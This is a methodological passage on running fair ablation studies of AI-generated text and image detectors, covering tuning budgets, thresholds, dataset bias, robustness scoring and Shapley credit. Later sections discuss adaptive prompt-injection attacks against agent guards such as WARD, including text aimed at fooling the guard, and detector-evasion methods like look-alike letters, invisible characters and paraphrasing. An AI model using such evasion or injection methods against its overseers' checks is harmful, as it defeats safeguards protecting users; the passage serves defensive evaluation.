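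Both papers are old and studied small image classifiers, and their percentages don't carry over to a modern text detector. The same problem appears in more recent work in other fields. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods for making models treat groups of people more equally. It reports that using the same training settings for every method can bias the comparison. Its own experiments included a separate search for the best settings for each method and dataset, which took over 10,000 GPU hours.

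The usual rule is to give every variant the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of trials, equally wide ranges of settings to try, and the same validation examples for choosing among them. The final settings can differ between variants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the requirement as a comparable opportunity to perform well.

Many ablations reuse the full system's settings for every variant. The objection is that this favours the full system, because the builder chose those settings to suit it. Suppose the builder of the invented detector tried 40 combinations of settings on the full system and kept the best. With those settings, the full system catches 78% of texts with look-alike letters, and the variant without the feature branch catches 74%. If the builder also tries 40 combinations on the variant and keeps the best, the variant catches 76%, and the measured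 effect of the branch falls from 4 points to 2.

Retuning each variant answers the design question better than sharing the full system's settings, because a builder who left the branch out would have tuned the detector without it. Shared settings take less work, though, and they change one thing at a time, whereas a retuned variant differs from the full system in its settings as well as its parts. If the full system is well tuned, shared settings will usually overstate what a component is worth, so a small effect is already good evidence that the component matters little, and only large effects need to be checked by retuning.

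The number of trials needed depends on their purpose. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examined this in reinforcement learning. In tasks with continuous controls, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. In tasks with discrete controls, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept improving. An ablation compares variants, so enough trials to produce a good detector may still be too few to rank the variants correctly.

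Systems given the same budget can also use different amounts of it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a comparison of programs that choose and tune models automatically, describes three systems that received the same time budget. Two treated it as a hard limit, while the third used it only to decide whether to begin another round, so it could run over. Reporting the time each system actually used was enough to reveal the difference.

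Some choices that affect a detector's results are made in its code and never appear on a list of settings. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested detectors that score images with existing networks and need no training of their own. One of them passes an image through part of an image generator and measures how closely the result resembles the original. Swapping the network that measures the resemblance raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. Resizing mattered even more for some generators. For images from BigGAN, an older generator, the AUROC was 0.911 with resizing and 0.528 without. If two variants of a detector resize images differently, an ablation that compares them may measure the effect of the resizing rather than the effect of the component being tested.

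### Refitting the combiner

A combiner fitted to the full set of scores may give unreasonable results when one is missing. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found this in their own detector of AI-generated images. Three models produce five scores, and a set of decision trees combines them into a probability that the image is AI-generated. When a model can't process an image, the combiner receives a marker for a missing value. On a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score was 0.019, meaning almost certainly real, yet the combiner gave a probability of 0.9985. With all five missing, it gave 0.9995.

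At each branching point, a decision tree of this kind sends missing values in a default direction. The combiner's training data had no missing values, so these directions were never learned, and nearly all of them happened to lead to "AI". An ablation that deletes scores from an already trained combiner also makes it rely on untrained defaults.

Singh and colleagues also deleted scores at random to see how much the choice of stand-in mattered. With half the scores gone and no refitting, the AUROC fell from 0.9985 to 0.878 with the missing-value marker, 0.873 with zeros and 0.938 with each score's average. When they refitted the combiner for each stand-in, the AUROCs were within 0.002 of one another. The choice of stand-in therefore hardly matters after refitting, at least for this kind of combiner.

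A fair comparison also requires refitting every system on the same data. An earlier draft of their paper claimed that the best single model, with two extra parameters to adjust its scores, beat the whole combination. But they had fitted those parameters on part of the face images used for the comparison, while the combiner had been fitted on a different collection. When both were fitted on the same labelled faces and tested on separate ones, the result reversed, with the combiner right on 98.05% of images and the adjusted single model on 96.60%.

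Using a plain average, the usual substitute for a fitted combiner, also requires care. Zhou and Wang averaged their best resemblance score with a score that measures how much added noise changes an image's features. The average had an AUROC of 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the resemblance score alone. The noise score was much better than the resemblance score on one generator, VQDM, but worse than guessing on two others, where it ranked generated images as more real than photographs. Removing the noise score from the average would make it look worthless, but part of the problem is that the average gives it the same weight and direction for every generator.

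### Resetting the threshold

Even a refitted combiner can produce scores on a different scale, so each variant needs its own threshold. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the best single model and the original combiner both classified 94.70% of face images correctly at a threshold of 0.5. They tied only because they shared that threshold; with separate thresholds chosen on training images, the single model scored 96.40% and the combiner 95.10%.

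The problem is easiest to see in a detector with two stages that flags a text if either stage flags it. Suppose each stage flags 1% of human texts. If their mistakes are independent, a human text passes both stages with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, and the detector's false positive rate is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 1.99%.

Removing a stage lowers the false positive rate to 1%. The variant is now stricter, so it would catch fewer attacked texts even if the removed stage had only flagged one text in a hundred at random.

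Suppose stage A alone catches 70% of attacked texts and stage B alone catches 50%. If their misses are independent too, together they catch 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%, so stage B seems to add 15 points. If the builder lowers stage A's threshold until it flags 1.99% of human texts, as the full system does, stage A alone might catch 76%. Stage B then adds 9 points, and the other 6 came from the full system's higher false alarm rate. The builder could instead hold both systems to a 1% false alarm rate, in which case each stage of the full system may flag only about 0.5% of human texts.

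Stages are rarely independent in practice. If two stages each flag 1% of human texts and either one can flag a text, the combined false alarm rate is 1% when they flag the same texts and 2% when they never overlap. The builder should therefore measure the combined rate on human texts that weren't used in training or tuning, with enough texts to keep chance from having much effect on the threshold. Requiring both stages to flag a text lowers the rate instead, to 0.01% if the stages are independent. Removing one stage then multiplies the false alarms by a hundred, which may make detection appear to improve.

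### When the dataset favours a component

Even with all of these controls in place, an ablation can mislead if the human and AI examples differ in some way unrelated to who made them. In the best-known case, from image detection, *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large benchmark of real photographs and images from eight generators. The photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression and carry slight traces of it. The generated images were PNG files, which don't, so a detector could do well by spotting compression.

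Grommelt and colleagues first compressed generated images and found that detectors trained on GenImage misclassified many more of them as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying traces of the generator, so they also compressed real PNG photographs, which have no such traces. One detector correctly classified 80.45% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

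Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for one network design and from 74.09% to 85.83% for another when detectors were trained on images with matching compression and similar sizes, even though the matched training sets had about 75,000 images instead of 320,000. The comparison is flawed because the matched detectors also received compressed versions of the generated test images. But in a separate test that matched only the compression, there were gains of 4 to 13 points at three levels of compression applied to all the test images.

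This kind of bias can make a component look better than it is. Image detectors often train on randomly compressed copies of their images, which usually makes them more robust. Grommelt and colleagues believe that part of the benefit comes from obscuring the difference in compression between the two classes. In an ablation on GenImage, the measured benefit of this augmentation would include the repair of a fault in the dataset. A builder whose two classes already have matching compression might gain much less from it.

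Something similar could happen to the invented text detector. Suppose its human texts came from published books with curly quotation marks, while the chatbot used straight ones. Without input cleaning, the classifier learns that unusual characters suggest a human author, so look-alike letters make a text seem human. Removing the cleaning lowers the score by 8 points on these data. If the builder converts all quotation marks in the training and test texts to straight ones and repeats the ablation, the drop might be 5 points. The other 3 would have come from the mismatch in quotation marks. Repeating an ablation on matched data is the most direct test for this problem.

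A standard robustness test may not reveal it. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose looking at how a change to an image moves the detector's score. If *C*(*x*) is the score for image *x* and *T* is a change such as compression, the score shift is

Δ = *C*(*T*(*x*)) − *C*(*x*).

The shift in the detector's score is averaged separately over real and generated images. Averages near zero mean the change hardly matters. If the scores of real images rise and those of generated images fall by similar amounts, the detector is losing its ability to tell them apart without leaning towards either class. If both scores shift in the same direction, that is a sign of bias towards one class.

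To show the difference, they trained three detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images. The figures are average score shifts over a range of compression levels.

| Training images | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression for both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only the generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

The two detectors with mismatched training data are biased in opposite directions. Yet Ricker and colleagues report that an ordinary robustness test, which compresses both real and generated images and measures accuracy, gives very similar results for the two detectors. They also tested six published detectors and found none completely free of bias. On one pair of datasets, compression improved the average accuracy of one of these detectors, AIDE, while also moving its scores towards "real".

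Other recent work has found the same kind of false improvement. One of the detectors tested by Zhou and Wang seemed to benefit from heavy compression, with its AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. When they saved all the images in the same JPEG format beforehand, the gain halved, and almost all of the remaining gain came from BigGAN. Scores on otherwise unaltered images changed by no more than 0.01, so the bias would not have been noticeable in ordinary results. Singh and colleagues discovered a similar fault in their face images only after a reviewer asked. In the sample they checked, all the real faces had one set of compression settings and all the generated ones had another. Their finding that a refitted combiner beats the best single model may therefore be partly due to the combiner recognising compression.

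Matching the files helps only with differences that someone has identified. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists image size, format, subject matter and processing among the properties that can reveal whether an image is real or generated. It describes methods that make each generated image from a real one, so that both have the same content and size. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) states that even with such pairs, detectors can still rely on shortcuts that nobody has identified.

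### A checklist for fair comparisons

| Part of the study | Hold fixed | Refit or reset | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, class balance, file formats and the division into training, validation and test sets | Replacement examples, if the component is data | Number of examples of each class that reached training |
| Training length | Maximum number of steps and the stopping rule | Stopping point, using validation examples | Steps completed and the point chosen |
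| Settings | Number of trials, width of the ranges and the score for choosing | Learning rate, weight decay and similar settings | Final settings, time used and, where possible, results with shared settings |
| Combiner | Type of rule and the examples for fitting it | Weights or trees | Any stand-in for a missing score |
| Threshold | Target FPR and the human examples for setting it | Threshold of every variant | Actual FPR on separate human examples |
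| Test data | Examples, file formats and the program that loads them | Nothing | Results on matched data and score shifts for each class |

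## Measuring the robustness of each variant

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two variants, even when they are compared at the same false positive rate. Suppose variant A catches 95% of unattacked AI texts and 85% of attacked ones, while variant B catches 80% and 78%. The attack penalty, the score on unattacked texts minus the score on attacked ones, is 10 points for A and 2 points for B. B is more robust by that measure, but A catches more of the attacked texts.

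### Level and penalty

Someone choosing a detector to run needs to know the level, which is the detection rate on attacked inputs. The penalty can't replace it, because a detector that catches nothing has a penalty of zero.

The penalty helps to explain what a component does. A component can raise detection under attack by making the detector better in general or by countering the attack itself, and the level doesn't separate the two. In terms of the leave-one-out effect Δ,

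penalty without *c* − penalty of the full system = Δ(*c*, attacked) − Δ(*c*, unattacked).

For look-alike letters, removing input cleaning from the invented detector raises the penalty by 8 − 0 = 8 points, from 13 to 21. Removing the feature branch changes the penalty by 4 − 5 = −1 point, from 13 to 12, even though the detector then catches fewer attacked texts. Reporting only penalties would therefore make the branch look like a weakness.

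An ablation table should therefore give every variant's score both with and without the attack. Readers can calculate the penalty from these two scores, but the penalty alone isn't enough to recover the level. If all the variants score about the same on unattacked inputs, level and penalty rank them the same way, so either is enough to compare them.

The two measures also rank published detectors differently. Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI text against eleven kinds of change in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars, which compares how two language models rate a text, from 74% to 30% at 1% FPR. The rate for RADAR, a trained classifier, fell only from 24% to 16%. Shill and Nandi describe the trained classifiers as nearly unaffected, but Binoculars still caught almost twice as many of the altered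 texts as RADAR.

### A separate score for each attack

The same study shows why an average over attacks is a poor summary. The figures below are TPR at 1% FPR for four of the nine detectors. The log-likelihood detector measures how probable the text is under a language model, and Fast-DetectGPT refines that idea.

| Detector | Unaltered | Synonyms | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Paraphrase |
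|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 16% | 80% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-2) | 38% | 11% | 61% | 0% | 26% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | 11% | 95% | 6% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Three of the four attacks make the log-likelihood detector much worse, but the fourth raises its detection rate so much that it catches 30% of altered texts on average, compared with 21% of unaltered ones. Averages can also mislead in an ablation if removing a component helps against one attack and hurts against another.

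An attacker who knows the results will pick whichever attack works best, so the lowest score in a row is a better measure of security than the average. For Binoculars, the lowest score is 16%. A stricter measure counts a text as caught only if the detector catches every attacked version of it. This accounts for an attacker who picks the best attack for each text.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack produces the same altered inputs for every detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the inputs to the particular detector under test, for instance by trying a change, observing the result and revising it. Fixed attacks take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they don't test how a detector performs when the attacker responds to it.

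Researchers on image classifiers learned from many failed defences that weak attacks can make a defence look robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of security evaluation. Authors then began to include adaptive attacks, but often weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose authors had already attempted adaptive evaluations. They read each paper and its source code for possible weaknesses, then designed an attack for that defence. They concluded only that the original tests had been too weak, not that the techniques were worthless.

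Work on prompt injection has run into the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing such defences, reports a similar gap for nearly all of them and recommends using adaptive attacks in development as well as in the final test. It also recommends testing on several benchmarks, because defences that worked on one often failed on others.

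An ablation needs to include adaptive attacks because they lower some variants' scores more than others. Some components stop fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences with attacks in three stages, and the attacker searched for prompts that evade the specific defence only in the third. One defence, a sanitizer, let through a noticeable share of attacks only at that stage. An ablation that used only the first two stages would have made the sanitizer seem to give almost complete protection.

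### Running the attack again on each variant

Running an adaptive attack once, against the full system, and then testing every variant on the resulting inputs is not enough. Those inputs exploit the full system's weaknesses, and a variant may have different ones. Here is what might happen with the invented detector, again in TPR at 1% FPR:

| Variant | Fixed look-alike letters | Adaptive attack on the full system, reused | Adaptive attack run on this variant |
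|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Without input cleaning | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Without feature branch | 74% | 47% | 41% |

The attack on the full system relies on changes that input cleaning can't undo. Some of those changes work less well against the variant without cleaning, because it gives more weight to the feature branch. When the same attack texts are reused on this variant, its detection rate is 8 percentage points higher than the full system's, which makes cleaning look harmful. When the attacker can start again against the variant, look-alike letters become useful and detection falls to 28%, which is 22 points below the full system.

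A fixed test set can also put a variant at a disadvantage. If the builder chose the test's look-alike letters from the table that the cleaning step uses, the cleaning can repair every altered letter. The variant without cleaning is then tested only on the attacks it is least equipped to handle, while the full system is never tested on a letter missing from its table.

For adaptive attacks, the leave-one-out effect needs a different test set on each side:

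Δ(*c*) = *S*(full system, *T*₁) − *S*(full system without *c*, *T*₂),

where *T*₁ holds the inputs that the attack produces against the full system and *T*₂ those that it produces against the variant. This seems to break the rule that all variants should face the same test data. What has to stay the same is the set of original texts, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's budget. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, specifies an attacker who knows the defence's policy. It also measures how much useful work the protected system still does, since a defence can stop attacks by blocking nearly everything.

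The budget matters because even a small chance of success adds up. If each attempt gets past a detector with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 5 attempts and 64% after 50. An adaptive attacker learns from failures and should do better. A report should therefore give the number of attempts with any score under adaptive attack, and scores at two or three attempt limits are more useful than one.

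An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, describes an attempt to test its defence with an automatic attacker. The attacker never got a signal that distinguished better candidates from worse ones, so it could not improve. *RAISED* does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Comparing the variants in an ablation is a partial check for this problem. If the same attack with the same budget beats the variant without a component but not the full system, the attack can at least work. If it fails on every variant, the ablation shows nothing about the components.

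### An ablation that adds components in steps

WARD is a guard model that checks a web page's HTML and a screenshot for prompt injections while an AI agent browses. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately measured its performance on ordinary detection, under attacks on the detector, and under adaptive attacks.

The guard first trains on overlay data and native data. The overlay data consists of real web pages with attacks inserted as pop-ups, banners and similar elements, and the native data consists of simulated sites with attacks in posts, emails and messages. The guard then trains on pages that also contain text aimed at the guard, such as a false statement that the page is harmless. In the last stage, an attacker model repeatedly searches for attacks that the guard misses, and the guard trains on them.

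The table gives results for the smaller of two versions. Recall, also called TPR, is the share of malicious pages that the guard flags. VPI is an outside benchmark. The last column shows how often an adaptive attacker succeeded within ten attempts.

| Training | Recall, own test set | Recall, VPI | Recall under attacks on the guard (in HTML / screenshot / both) | Adaptive attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
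| Native data only | 95.33% | 99.35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Overlay data only | 86.40% | 76.47% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both kinds of data | 98.80% | 98.69% | 62.18% / 89.14% / 65.83% | Not tested |
| + attacks on the guard | 99.33% | 99.35% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 28.75% |
| + adaptive training | 99.60% | 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 5.62% |

The last two stages together add less than a point to ordinary detection on WARD's own test set and little more than a point on VPI, but they have large effects on the other measures. Training on attacks on the guard raised recall by 11 to 38 points, and adaptive training cut the attacker's success rate by 23 points. The larger version shows the same pattern, with the attacker's success rate falling from 21.88% to 3.12%.

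The figures for attacks on the guard are averages over five benchmarks, and the results vary widely between them. Before the larger version was trained on such attacks, its recall averaged 41.34% when the text appeared in both the HTML and the screenshot, but it was 88.67% on WARD's own test set and 17.32% on VPI.

Cao and colleagues conclude that every stage is necessary, but they added the stages in one fixed order, which can't show this. They always ran adaptive training after training on attacks on the guard. If they had run it directly after training on the ordinary data, it might have made the guard resistant to both kinds of attack, and the middle stage would then be unnecessary. They also didn't run the adaptive attack on the version trained only on ordinary data, so the middle stage's effect on adaptive attacks is unknown. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the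 components are added, and testing this requires other study designs.

The ablation also gives recall without false positive rates. A stage that only made the guard flag more steps would raise recall too. The finished guard has a low false positive rate, between 0.20% and 0.35% of steps in ordinary browsing tasks, but the intermediate versions might have had higher or lower rates, which could partly explain the gains in recall from one stage to the next.

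### When training and test attacks overlap

If a component was trained on the attack used in the test, the result shows robustness to that attack only. WARD's adaptive test used the same attack framework and attacker model, Gemini 3 Flash, as its adaptive training. The test used unfamiliar sites and allowed ten attempts per page instead of five, and Cao and colleagues argue that the attacks were new because the attacker writes them to fit each page. That is reasonable as far as the wording goes, but an attacker model may produce patterns that recur across sites, and the guard could have learned those.

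Cao and colleagues also tested the finished WARD guard against the adaptive attack from PIArena, with GPT-5.1 as the attacker, on 1,700 text tasks such as question answering and summarising. The attack succeeded 3.23% of the time against the smaller version and 3.08% against the larger one, compared with 46% to 92% against three other defences. This is good evidence that WARD resists attacks beyond those used in its training. But they tested only the finished guard this way, so it is unclear how much of that resistance came from adaptive training.

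Testing each trained version under every test condition gives a clearer answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* for a detector that sorts texts into four classes, from purely human to fully AI-generated. They trained one version on unaltered texts only, a second on those plus texts rewritten once by the automatic paraphraser DIPPER, and a third on all of these plus texts rewritten twice. They tested each version on all three kinds of text, and on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which none of the versions had trained on. The table shows accuracy on news articles, with GPT-4o as the source of the AI writing.

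| Training texts | Test: unaltered | Test: with one rewrite | Test: with one and two rewrites | Test: GPT-5.1 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.05% | 76.95% | 66.52% | 62.12% |
| With one rewrite | 98.61% | 94.75% | 93.21% | 86.91% |
| With one and two rewrites | 96.38% | 93.96% | 92.44% | 87.19% |

Reading down a column compares the versions on the same test, so a harder test set can't be mistaken for an effect of training. Training on single rewrites raised accuracy by 18 points on the test with single rewrites and by 25 points on the unfamiliar paraphraser. The benefit therefore extends beyond DIPPER, but only partly, since the second version's penalty is about 12 points on the unfamiliar paraphraser, compared with about 4 on single rewrites. Adding double rewrites to the training brought no clear further gain, even on the test that contained them.

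If the test sets follow the same recipe as the training sets, the attacked test sets also contain unaltered texts, which raise the scores. Suppose the test with one rewrite contains all four original classes and one paraphrase of each of the three AI-involved classes, in equal numbers. An overall accuracy of 76.95% would mean that the first version classified only about 49% of the paraphrases correctly, against about 90% for the second. The second version's advantage on attacked texts would therefore be 41 points instead of 18. For this reason, attacked and unattacked inputs should have separate scores.

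Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of paraphrased training data. Training on a quarter of it raised accuracy on texts rewritten once from 76.95% to 90.78%, nearly four-fifths of the gain from using all of it. Removing the data entirely would not have shown how quickly its benefit levels off. Robustness to paraphrasing did not make the detector robust to a change of generator. When the detector learned from GPT-4o texts and judged unparaphrased texts by Claude, training on single rewrites lowered accuracy from 93.87% to 90.62%. With the generators swapped, it raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

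Results on unseen attacks are hard to interpret without a common test set. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) built a detector that marks which passages of a mixed text an AI wrote. Their main score is the share of AI passages that the detector locates at least roughly. They altered texts in five ways, including misspellings and invisible characters, and included a sixth condition called "all mixed".

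| Training attacks | Test attacks | Passages located |
|---|---|---|
| All six | All six, plus unaltered texts | 0.45 |
| "All mixed" only | The five individual attacks | 0.33 |
| The five individual attacks | "All mixed" only | 0.42 |

The first two rows use different test texts, so the 0.12 drop between them may not be due to the individual attacks being new to the detector. Teja and colleagues also report scores on each individual attack, which range from 0.31 to 0.36 and average 0.33. If those scores come from the fully trained detector, as their label suggests, it did no better on the five attacks than the version that had never trained on them separately, and the whole drop would come from a harder test set. Testing both versions on the same texts would settle the matter. "All mixed" appears to combine the other five attacks, so they are probably not entirely new in either test. A claim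 about unseen attacks needs a held-out attack of a different kind.

### Changing the human texts too

Most robustness tests alter the AI texts and leave the human texts unchanged. But people also run their writing through grammar checkers and copy it between programs, which can introduce odd characters. A detector that treats any alteration as a sign of AI will look robust in such a test, but it will also flag altered human texts as AI-written.

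Shill and Nandi measured the difference by computing AUROC twice for every attack. The one-sided score compares attacked AI texts with unaltered human texts:

AUROC₁ = AUROC(*S*(*H*), *S*(*M*ₐ)).

The two-sided score compares attacked AI texts with human texts that have undergone the same attack:

AUROC₂ = AUROC(*S*(*H*ₐ), *S*(*M*ₐ)).

Here *S* is the detector's score, *H* and *M* are the human and machine texts, and the subscript *a* marks the attacked versions. Inserting invisible characters raised the log-likelihood detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996 in the one-sided test. In the two-sided test, the AUROC fell to 0.576, not much better than guessing. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of altered human texts, so its 95% detection rate against invisible characters did not show that it could tell machine text from human text.

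The study tested 99 combinations of detector and attack on one collection of texts. In the one-sided test, the attack appeared to improve the detector in 22 combinations. The two-sided test showed no improvements, and in 39 combinations the attack made the detector significantly worse. On a second collection, 17 of 63 combinations showed a gain in the one-sided test, but none did in the two-sided test.

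Altering only the AI texts can reverse the result of an ablation. Shill and Nandi added a cleaning step that removes invisible characters, and it returned every detector to roughly its normal performance. With cleaning, the log-likelihood detector catches about 21% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones. Without it, the detector catches 95% of AI texts that contain invisible characters, but it also flags nearly all human texts that contain them. A researcher who altered only the AI texts would see cleaning lower the detection rate by about 74 points and miss that it also prevents these false positives.

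Replacing a component with a better one can mislead in the same way. When Shill and Nandi gave Fast-DetectGPT a stronger pair of language models, its AUROC on unaltered texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854. But it also flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, up from 2%.

These false alarms show up only if the threshold stays the same across attacks, so the builder should set each variant's threshold once, on unaltered human texts, and keep it for every test. An operator couldn't reset the threshold for each attack without knowing which texts someone had altered.

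Two-sided testing works best for changes that don't affect authorship. If an AI paraphrases a human essay, it is debatable whether the result still counts as human, but Shill and Nandi keep the human label. In the four-class study, Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only texts with some AI involvement, so their detector may have learned partly to recognise the paraphraser. Its success on GPT-5.1 paraphrases doesn't rule this out, because different paraphrasers may leave similar traces.

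The same question applies to WARD's perfect recall under attacks on the guard. In training, text aimed at the guard appeared only on malicious pages, and the test measured recall on malicious pages only. The guard could score 100% by flagging any page that contains such text, without detecting the attack on the agent. That might be an acceptable policy, but testing the guard on harmless pages with similar text, such as a tutorial on prompt injection, would show how many false positives it produces.

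### The attack has components too

The attack used to measure robustness can itself have several parts, and some may add nothing. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Less Is More?* for AutoAttack, which tests image classifiers with four attacks. It runs them in a fixed order and passes on only the images on which earlier attacks failed. The first three attacks use the model's gradients, which indicate how to alter the pixels to increase its error. The fourth uses only the model's outputs.

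The table shows the share of 1,000 small photographs for which the attacks succeeded against each of four defended models, in one representative configuration. The fourth model's defence works by obscuring its gradients.

| Attacks in use | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Queries per image, model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| First two | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
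| First three | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| All four | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

For the first three models, the last two attacks more than quadrupled the number of queries but succeeded on almost no additional images. For the fourth model, the last attack reduced the share of images that seemed safe from 24.4% to 13.5%, and the true share may be lower still. The third attack reduced this share by at most a tenth of a point for any model, but it was run only on images that had survived the first two attacks, so it may still be strong by itself.

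A builder can save much computation by using only the first two attacks while developing the variants. The final comparison should include all four, or at least run the fourth on a sample of images from every variant. Some components, such as a cleaning step that rounds pixel values, can obscure gradients as a side effect. The full system would then resist the shorter attack better than the variant without that step, and the cleaning would appear to add robustness that the fourth attack could show to be false.

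## Dividing the credit among components

Suppose a detector has two stages and flags an input if either stage does. Each stage alone catches 90% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks, so the detector catches 99%. Removing either stage lowers the detection rate by 9 points, and removing both lowers it by 99. A table of single removals would account for only 18 of the 99 points and make both stages look unimportant, even if every comparison in it were fair.

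The two stages are redundant, because each catches most of what the other would catch. Measuring each stage alone doesn't solve the problem, since each would get 90 points, for a total of 180 instead of 99. Adding the stages one at a time gives the right total, but the first stage added gets 90 points and the second gets 9. Components can also be complementary, so that each does more when the other is present. Removing either one then also removes some of the other's benefit, so the losses from the single removals add up to more than the two components achieve together.

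### Rules for assigning credit

Let *v*(*S*) be the score of the system that has only the components in the set *S*, where higher scores are better. *N* is the set of all *k* components, and ∅ is the set with none of them.

| Rule | Credit for component *c* | Systems to test | For *k* = 3 | For *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *c*) | *k* + 1 | 4 | 11 |
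| Each component alone | *v*(*c* only) − *v*(∅) | *k* + 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Adding in steps | *v*(*S* with *c*) − *v*(*S*), where *S* holds the components added before *c* | *k* + 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Factorial design | Plain average of *v*(*S* with *c*) − *v*(*S*) over every set *S* that lacks *c* | 2^*k* | 8 | 1,024 |
| Shapley value | Average gain when *c* joins, over every order of adding the components | 2^*k* | 8 | 1,024 |

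A factorial design tests every combination of components present and absent, so it also measures interactions. For two components *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*v*(*a* and *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅).

A negative result indicates that the components are redundant, and a positive one that they complement each other. For the two stages, the result is 99 − 90 − 90 + 0 = −81.

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. Applied to a detector, it starts with no components, adds them in some order and records how much the score changes when *c* joins. It then averages that change over all possible orders. If *s* is the number of components in *S*, the formula is

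φ(*c*) = sum, over all sets *S* without *c*, of [*s*! (*k* − *s* − 1)! / *k*!] × [*v*(*S* with *c*) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *c*. With three components, it is ⅓ for adding *c* to nothing, ⅙ for adding it to either of the others alone, and ⅓ for adding it to both. The values add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅) because every order starts with the empty system and ends with the full one.

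Each of the two stages has a Shapley value of (90 + 9)/2 = 49.5 points. In the invented detector, single removals understated the joint gain of 38 points from input cleaning and the feature branch against look-alike letters, and single additions overstated it. With the bare classifier as the starting system, the Shapley values are (34 + 8)/2 = 21 for cleaning and (30 + 4)/2 = 17 for the feature branch, totaling 38. These values weight both orders of adding the components equally, but they don't predict the effect of any particular change. An operator who removed cleaning from the full detector would lose 8 points, not 21.

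### All seven combinations of one detector

Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, tested every combination of three components. Binoculars (B), described earlier, compares how two language models rate a text. RoBERTa (R) is a smaller language model they trained to recognise AI text. The text features (T) are five measurements, including average word length and variation in sentence length. A random forest, a large set of decision trees, combines the components' outputs into a verdict.

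For the attack, they ran 201 AI texts through GPTinf, a paraphrasing tool sold for evading detectors, and mixed them with 201 unaltered human texts. The scores are F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

| Components | F1, unattacked | F1, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7497 | 0.5533 |
| R | 0.7586 | 0.6594 |
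| T | 0.7207 | 0.6682 |
| R and B | 0.7644 | 0.5765 |
| T and B | 0.8035 | 0.6340 |
| T and R | 0.7636 | 0.6511 |
| T, R and B | 0.8061 | 0.6716 |

On paraphrased texts, adding Binoculars lowers the score of RoBERTa by 0.0829 and that of the text features by 0.0342, but raises the score by 0.0205 when both are already present. Adding RoBERTa raises the score of Binoculars by 0.0232 but lowers that of the text features by 0.0171. A paper that added the components in the order B, R, T would therefore report that RoBERTa helps against paraphrasing, while one that used T, R, B would report that it hurts.

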